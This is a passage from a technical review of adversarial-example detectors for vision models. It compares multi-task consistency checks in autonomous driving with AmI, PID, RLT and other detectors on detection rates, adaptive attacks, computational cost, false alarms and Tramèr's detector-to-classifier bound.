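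Chen and colleagues say that pairs of dissimilar models did worse because the attack transferred less between them, which left their outputs more consistent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack cut its target's mAP to 2.8 or less in every case, and a model that inaccurate should disagree with an unharmed one. Disagreement on normal frames probably matters more. Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a transformer backbone, predicted large numbers of objects even on unaltered images, so a low consistency score was weaker evidence of an attack.

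An operator chooses a pair of models whose average score is high on normal frames and low on attacked frames. This selection requires adversarial examples, although running the detector does not. The operator can avoid needing them by relying on the rule that similar models work best.

That rule has a drawback for a moving car. When similar models fail together, the detector raises an alarm, but neither model's output is usable. By contrast, Faster R-CNN still had an mAP of 24.7 after the attack on Mask2Former. The alarm wouldn't identify which model to trust, but at least one would still be working.

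The 99.9% also applies only to strong perturbations. The AUC fell as the perturbation got smaller, but small perturbations can still do harm. At 4/255, the attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 30.2 to 18.7.

Chen and colleagues also printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to fool the detection model, and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. The detection model failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the adversarial-example detector logged an alarm. The vehicle's driving software did not receive the alarm. The test shows that the method can work on a car's own processor, but one sign is too little evidence to estimate how often it would work.

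### When the second model is free

Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN together take up 350 MB and process 20 frames per second. Chen and colleagues compare this with RobustDet, a method for making a detection model harder to fool. When they applied RobustDet to Faster R-CNN, it took up 643 MB and processed 11 frames per second.

They did not time the comparison step separately, but it should take almost no computation. Matching 100 boxes from one model against 100 from the other requires 10,000 overlap calculations. At about 15 arithmetic operations each, that is about 150,000 operations, while one pass through a ResNet-50 takes about four billion even for a small image. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that a similar check took negligible time compared with the network's forward pass.

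If the car needs both models for driving, the comparison is the only overhead. If it runs one of them just for the detector, all the resources that model uses are overhead too, as with PID's second classifier.

The best pair may well be in the category that needs more computation. Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an added branch for masks, so a car that runs it already gets boxes and labels and has little obvious need for a separate Faster R-CNN. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) puts the extra computation for the masks at about 20%, so adding Faster R-CNN only to detect attacks would increase computation by about 83% (1/1.2).

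Running separate object detection and instance segmentation models can still make sense, because the detection model can learn from more images. BDD100K's model pages list 70,000 training images for object detection and 7,000 for instance segmentation. An operator who keeps both models for accuracy can add the consistency check with little extra computation.

### Labels that already exist

AmI gets its semantic information from face attributes that people label specifically for the detector. Multi-task consistency gets it from the boxes, masks and class names that people added to images to train the driving models. These labels take far more work than marking noses on a few portraits, and *BDD100K* notes that instance masks are harder to obtain than boxes, but the developers need them anyway.

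The alarms are also easier to interpret than AmI's. An engineer can see that one model detected a stop sign at a certain place and the other did not, whereas an AmI alarm shows only that two networks identified different people.

The comparison works only if the tasks describe the same things. Detection and segmentation both label objects, but a depth map contains only distances, so it has no labels to match. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations of tasks would need a new score.

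### Tasks that share a backbone

Many driving systems save computation by using one backbone for several tasks, with a small separate output network for each. Chen and colleagues gave every task its own complete model. Some of their pairs had the same type of backbone, but no two models shared one, so they have not tested the arrangement that needs the least computation.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that performs four tasks with a shared ResNet-18. A white-box attack on distance estimation alone, designed to make near objects look far away, lowered segmentation performance by 40% and object detection by 38.9%. Motion detection fell by only 4.4%, mainly because it also uses the previous frame, which the attacker had not altered. Tasks that share a network can therefore fail together, but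 Sobh and colleagues did not measure whether the wrong outputs agreed with each other, as they would have to for the attack to pass a consistency check.

Klingner and colleagues tested a detector on a network that uses a shared backbone for depth estimation and segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. An object's outline should appear in the photograph, the depth map and the segmentation, so the detector compares the edges in each pair and flags the frame if at least two of the three comparisons fall below their thresholds. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 85% of PGD examples of strength 4 and all those of strength 8 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. On KITTI, another driving dataset, it detected 31% and 71%, respectively.

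Two of those three comparisons use the photograph itself, and a small perturbation barely changes its edges. This gives the detector a fixed reference even if both tasks fail in the same way, which it would lack if it compared only their outputs. However, the edge check flagged 99% of Cityscapes images with harmless random noise of strength 4, more than it flagged under PGD, so a noisy camera could set it off constantly.

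Adding more tasks does not reliably make a network harder to attack. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that training on extra tasks helps under certain conditions. *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* tested 935 combinations of tasks and found that the benefit depended on how the attacker's changes were measured and how large they were. The vulnerability of each added task mattered more than the number of tasks. Both papers study resistance to attack rather than detection, but they suggest that a check comparing five tasks would not necessarily be safer than a check comparing two.

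### Honest disagreement

Two good models can give different predictions for a distant cyclist or a car half hidden behind a van. If each detects eight objects in a crowded scene but only six match, the score is 12/16, or 0.75, even without an attack. Small objects are especially difficult to detect, and on normal images Faster R-CNN's mAP was 54.4 for large objects and 12.4 for small ones. Chen and colleagues don't report consistency scores by object size, weather or time of day, so it isn't clear where the false alarms would occur.

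Differences between the two tasks' object classes can also lower the score. BDD100K has ten classes for detection and eight for instance segmentation. If a street contains four cars and four objects from the two extra classes, perfect models would score 0.67. The high average scores on normal frames suggest that Chen and colleagues left such objects out of the count, and an operator would have to do the same.

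False alarms add up quickly on video. At 20 frames per second, a false positive rate of 5% means one false alarm every second, and a rate of 0.1% means 72 an hour. Chen and colleagues report that the Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN pair detected 99.9% of attacks, but they don't give the false positive rate at that threshold. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would remove isolated alarms, but if two models' predictions differ on a parked van, they will probably keep differing until the car passes it.

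### An attacker who aims at both tasks

Chen and colleagues tried two attacks on both models at once. The joint attack maximises the sum of the models' errors, L_det + L_seg. The adaptive attack also tries to make the outputs agree, using the weighted objective

β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg),

where L_con is the cosine similarity between the objects that the two models propose before they discard duplicates. A larger β puts more weight on agreement.

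| Attack | Detection mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detection only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack badly degraded both models' predictions and raised the score well above its level under the simpler attacks, but not to its normal level. At β = 0.995, the detector's AUC was still 95%. This is much better than PID's 58% to 87% against an attacker who knew both models, although the tasks and perturbation limits differ.

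The mAP figures match a pair of models with different backbones, a RetinaNet with a transformer and a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50. The pairs that reached 99.9% may be easier to fool in a coordinated way because their models are so similar.

The attack could also be stronger, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It pushes both models away from the truth and then tries to make their errors agree, and these goals can conflict. Similarly, when Klingner and colleagues added edge consistency to an attack on both of their tasks, detection at strength 4 on KITTI rose from 26% to 28%. About three quarters of the attacked images got past the detector at that strength, although Klingner and colleagues concluded that even a fully informed attacker can't fool it.

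A more direct approach would be to choose one false scene, such as the real street without its pedestrian, and push both models towards it. Making the models agree would then be part of the attacker's main goal instead of competing with it. Most of the false scene would consist of real objects that both models already report correctly, so the attacker would have to change very little. Han and colleagues attacked PID in much this way, by aiming both classifiers at the same wrong label. Chen and colleagues list coordinated attacks on several tasks as future work.

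## What the detectors need and what they cost to run

A car that already runs two vision models can compare their outputs with almost no extra computation, but adding a large transformer to check a ResNet-50 multiplies the computation by about 16. The table lists what each detector needs. "Not reported" means the paper gives no running time, and a dash means the running time is unspecified.

| Detector | Comparison version | Extra information | Preparation | Internal layers? | Passes per input | Measured running cost |
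|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Same network, filtered images | None | Choose filters and a threshold | No | 4 with three filters | – |
| AmI | Copy with neurons strengthened and weakened | Human labels for eyes, nose and mouth | Find witnesses, choose settings | Yes | 2 | Not reported |
| SID | Second classifier behind a wavelet layer | Adversarial examples | Train the classifier and a small detector | No, but needs class scores | 1 through each classifier | – |
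| PID | Separate classifier | A suitable second model | Choose a threshold, sometimes train the model further | No | 1 through each classifier | Not reported |
| BEYOND | Self-supervised model, altered copies | A suitable outside model | Add a classification layer, choose thresholds | No | 1, plus 51 through the outside model | 1.12 seconds |
| RLT | Same network, transformed images | None | Train recovery modules and transformations, calibrate | Yes | 2 to 7 | 0.491 billion operations, time not reported |
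| Multi-task consistency | Model for a related task | Boxes and masks, which the driving models need anyway | Choose a pair and a threshold | No | 1 through each model | 20 frames per second for both models |

The detectors that require the least from the operator tend to need the most computation. Feature squeezing, PID and BEYOND work without access to the protected network's layers, but they need extra passes or a larger model. AmI and RLT use the internal layers and can run with two passes through a network of the original size.

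### Adding up the cost

Let F be the computation for one pass through the protected network, and G the computation that the detector adds to each input. P is the one-off cost of preparation, and N is the number of inputs that the detector screens before someone has to prepare it again. The average cost per input is then

F + G + P/N.

The last term can be huge or negligible, depending on how many inputs the operator screens. If an operator trains SID's second classifier for 90 rounds on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, and learning from an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, the training takes about 350 million forward passes. That adds 350 passes per input if the operator screens a million inputs, but only about a third of a pass if the operator screens a billion. The computation needed for training, which kept Han and colleagues from testing SID on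 ImageNet, is therefore a serious obstacle for researchers with 1,000 test images but a minor one for a busy online service.

N starts again whenever the protected network changes. A new version of VGG-Face would need new witnesses, although the labelled faces could be reused. RLT might need new recovery modules. PID would probably need only a new threshold, so it suits a network that changes every few weeks.

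Running the two models in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation. If the protected network takes 5 milliseconds and the second model takes 60, running one after the other takes 65 milliseconds and running them side by side takes 60. Running in parallel almost halves the delay for AmI, whose two passes take similar time, but shortens it very little for PID when the second model is much slower. Parallel running also requires enough hardware for both models at once. An operator could instead return the answer immediately and run the check afterwards if a late alarm is still useful, as it would be for suspending an abusive account but not for unlocking a door.

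### Checking only some inputs

If the second model takes 15 times as much computation as the protected network, checking every input brings the total to 1 + 15 = 16 times that of the protected network alone. Checking only 10% of inputs brings it to 1 + 0.10 × 15 = 2.5 times.

Choosing the 10% is difficult because a strong attack can make the protected network very confident. In the original feature squeezing tests on ImageNet, the network was much more confident about BIM examples than about normal images. A rule that sends only low-confidence predictions to the second model would therefore mostly check normal images and leave most of the BIM examples unchecked.

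The system's overall detection rate is the share of attacks that the selection rule picks out, multiplied by the second model's detection rate on those attacks. If the rule selects 60% of attacks and the second model detects 95% of those, the system detects 57%. An attacker who can get past the selection rule doesn't have to fool the second model.

Random selection avoids this problem because the image doesn't affect whether it gets checked. Checking a random 10% of inputs with the same second model would catch only 9.5% of attacks, so a single attack would usually go undetected. But someone who sends 50 adversarial examples would have a 99% chance of triggering at least one alarm (1 − 0.905⁵⁰). Random checks therefore wouldn't reliably protect a car from one altered stop sign, but they could help a website find abusive accounts.

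Attackers can also exploit a selection rule to increase the operator's costs. If they flood the system with inputs that the rule selects, the computation rises back towards 16 times the original.

### Comparisons of running cost

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) retested eight detectors under the same conditions on four datasets and ranked their training effort, storage and added delay. Only one of the eight, feature squeezing, is in the table above. The next table shows results for four of the eight on CIFAR-10, averaged over white-box attacks not designed to evade the detector.

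| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Training effort | Extra storage | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 43.9% | 5.1% | Very low | None | Medium |
| MagNet, reconstruction check only | 10.1% | 0.8% | Medium | Medium | Small |
| LID | 67.1% | 10.0% | High | Very small | Very small |
| NIC | 78.7% | 10.1% | High | High | High |

NIC, which trains extra classifiers for every layer of the protected network, detected the most attacks but ranked worst on storage, delay and training time. Part of its lead in detection comes from a false positive rate twice that of feature squeezing. Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that every detector they reviewed falls short on at least one of those three measures.

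The ranks don't show the size of the overhead. NIC ranks high for delay, but its measured runtime overhead on a ResNet-50 is cited as at most 28%. Feature squeezing ranks only medium, even though using three filters requires three extra passes. One reason may be that those passes can run at the same time, while NIC needs the results from every layer before it can produce a decision.

Yun and colleagues give operation counts instead of ranks, although they are comparing their own detector with its competitors. For a ResNet-110, they count 0.286 billion operations for LNG, fewer than for RLT or BEYOND. But when BEYOND's developers timed the detectors, LNG was about eight times slower than BEYOND, probably because searching its stored examples takes time that an operation count leaves out. An operator would need to time a detector on the hardware that will run it.

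Storage can also rule out a detector. Yun and colleagues calculate that 40,000 stored examples of 1,024 numbers each take up about 24 times as much space as a ResNet-110's parameters. Some detectors also store a graph of which examples are close to each other. A full table of connections has 40,000 × 40,000 entries, which brings the total to about 948 times the network's parameters. Detectors that need outside models are a particular problem for small networks. Three common self-supervised models have between 31 and 264 times as many parameters as the MobileNet in the same comparison, so a phone that can run the MobileNet might not have room for them.

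### Hardware for running detectors

Some detectors are slow mainly because ordinary processors run their calculations inefficiently. *DNNShield* (2022) describes a detector that randomly leaves out some of the protected network's weights, in an amount that varies by input. In software on a graphics processor, the overhead was 15 to 25 times the unprotected network's running time. A specialised accelerator design reduced this to between 1.53 and 2 times, close to the time AmI's two passes take.

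This saving probably wouldn't apply to PID. Its second model is an ordinary neural network, which graphics processors already run efficiently, so the computational burden comes from the amount of computation rather than its irregularity.

Other designs try to run a network and its defence together. *DNNGuard*, by Wang, Hou and colleagues, proposes an accelerator that combines different kinds of processing unit to do this. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in sDNNGuard, which coordinates simultaneous execution for defences that change the network, add a detection network or purify the input. *Ptolemy* (2020) also proposes architectural support for making neural networks more robust. Such hardware can shorten the delay and use the chip more fully, but it still has to carry out the second network's calculations. Operators who rent standard cloud processors can't benefit from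 these designs.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector that needs little computation can still create a lot of work if people have to review its false alarms. Tao and colleagues reported a detection rate of 94% and a false positive rate of 9.91% for AmI. At those rates, if a million inputs include 100 adversarial examples, AmI catches 94 of them and also flags about 99,090 normal inputs, so about one alarm in 1,055 is a real attack. If a person spends 30 seconds on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 827 hours.

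The next table keeps the detection rate at 94% and shows how far the false positive rate would have to fall.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 9.91% | 99,090 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48% |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, about half of the alarms are false. A stricter threshold would also miss more attacks, and AmI has no threshold to adjust. Confirming such a low rate also takes a lot of data. Under the calibration rule that Yun and colleagues use, an operator needs at least 9,999 normal images to set a threshold for that rate.

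A face recognition system could request a second photograph after an alarm and reject the person only if AmI flags both. If the two results were independent, the false positive rate would fall from 9.91% to 0.98%, and the detection rate would fall from 94% to about 88%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a beard or glasses that cause a false alarm on the first photograph will probably cause another on the second.

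### When a detector lowers overall accuracy

Yun and colleagues measured how RLT changes the accuracy of a whole system. They counted a normal image as correct only if the network classified it correctly and the detector accepted it. For attacked images they used robust accuracy, which also counts an image as correct if the detector flags it.

Without a detector, their ResNet-110 was correct on 92.49% of normal CIFAR-10 images and on none of the PGD examples. With RLT at a 5% false positive rate, it was correct on 88.70% of normal images and 99.27% of PGD examples. If a share p of the inputs is adversarial, RLT raises overall accuracy only when

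88.70(1 − p) + 99.27p > 92.49(1 − p).

This requires p to be above about 3.7%. If 100 in a million inputs are attacks, RLT would discard about 37,900 correct answers to stop 99 of them.

The detector can still be worthwhile, because this measure gives a successful attack the same weight as a rejected normal image. It is worth using if stopping one attack matters more than losing about 380 correct answers. The comparable figure for AmI is about 1,050 false alarms per attack stopped. A bank might accept that ratio for large transfers, but it would make little sense for a photo-sorting app.

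Yun and colleagues also propose a way to choose a threshold when the attack rate is unknown. They multiply the system's accuracy on normal images by its accuracy on attacked ones and choose the false positive rate that gives the highest product. The table shows three of their settings for FGSM.

| False positive rate | Normal images | Attacked images | Product | Lower of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
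| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 65.55% | 71.43% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 81.04% | 88.53% |
| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 82.28% | 84.60% |

A false positive rate of 5% is a better choice than 10%, because the worst-case accuracy is 88.53% instead of 84.60%. The worst case, shown in the last column, is the lower of the accuracies on normal and attacked images. It is a better guide than the product, which is higher at 10%, because overall accuracy always lies between the two accuracies and so can't fall below the lower one at any attack rate.

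When an operator knows that at most 1% of inputs are attacks, both approaches use a false positive rate of 1% and have an overall accuracy of at least 91.57%. These settings apply only to FGSM, and a stronger attack could change them.

### What a very high detection rate implies

Detectors that need little compute and have near-perfect results deserve particular suspicion, because Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large, though too slow for practical use.

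A number line shows why the size halves. Suppose a normal image of a cat is at 0 and the detector is robust up to a distance of 8. The classifier looks for an accepted point within 4 of its input. If an attacker moves the image to 4, the search covers 0 to 8. That range includes the original, and every accepted point in it has the label "cat". If the attacker moves the image to 5, the search covers 1 to 9, so it misses the original and might find an accepted point beyond 8 with the label "dog".

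Error-correcting codes follow the same principle. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

To test a published claim, Tramèr adds the detector's false positive rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate. He subtracts the total from 100% to get the system's minimum claimed robust accuracy, and compares this with the best known classifier at half the perturbation size. The ImageNet results for feature squeezing imply a robust accuracy of at least 67% for L2 perturbations up to 1.0, and therefore a classifier that is 67% accurate for perturbations up to 0.5. The best classifier in his comparison reached 54%. Han and colleagues later found that strong attacks get past feature squeezing.

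The same test works on RLT's results. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector missed 0.73% of ordinary PGD attacks with a limit of 8/255, and the classifier got 7.51% of normal images wrong. If PGD were the worst possible attack, the system's robust accuracy would be at least 86.76%. That would imply that a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, but the best one Tramèr cites without extra training data reached about 79%. It is more likely that a stronger attack exists, and the adaptive attack that Yun and colleagues ran is one.

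Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing time would make the implied classifier do much better than practical ones. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. His construction needs no more training data than the detector does.

The test can't be applied to every detector. It requires a detection rate at a known false positive rate, but Han and colleagues report only AUCs for PID. It also requires a perturbation limit, which Tao and colleagues don't state in their paper on AmI.

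The proof doesn't apply to patches because patch size doesn't behave like a distance. If an attacker puts one small patch in the top left corner of an image and another in the bottom right, each change is small, but a single patch would have to be large to cover both.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of a given size can serve as a detector for changes twice as large. The detector rejects any input close to a point that the classifier labels differently. It also rejects normal images near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on normal images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

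Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, fit this relationship closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255. The option to reject an input roughly doubled the size of the changes these defences could withstand, without raising their accuracy.
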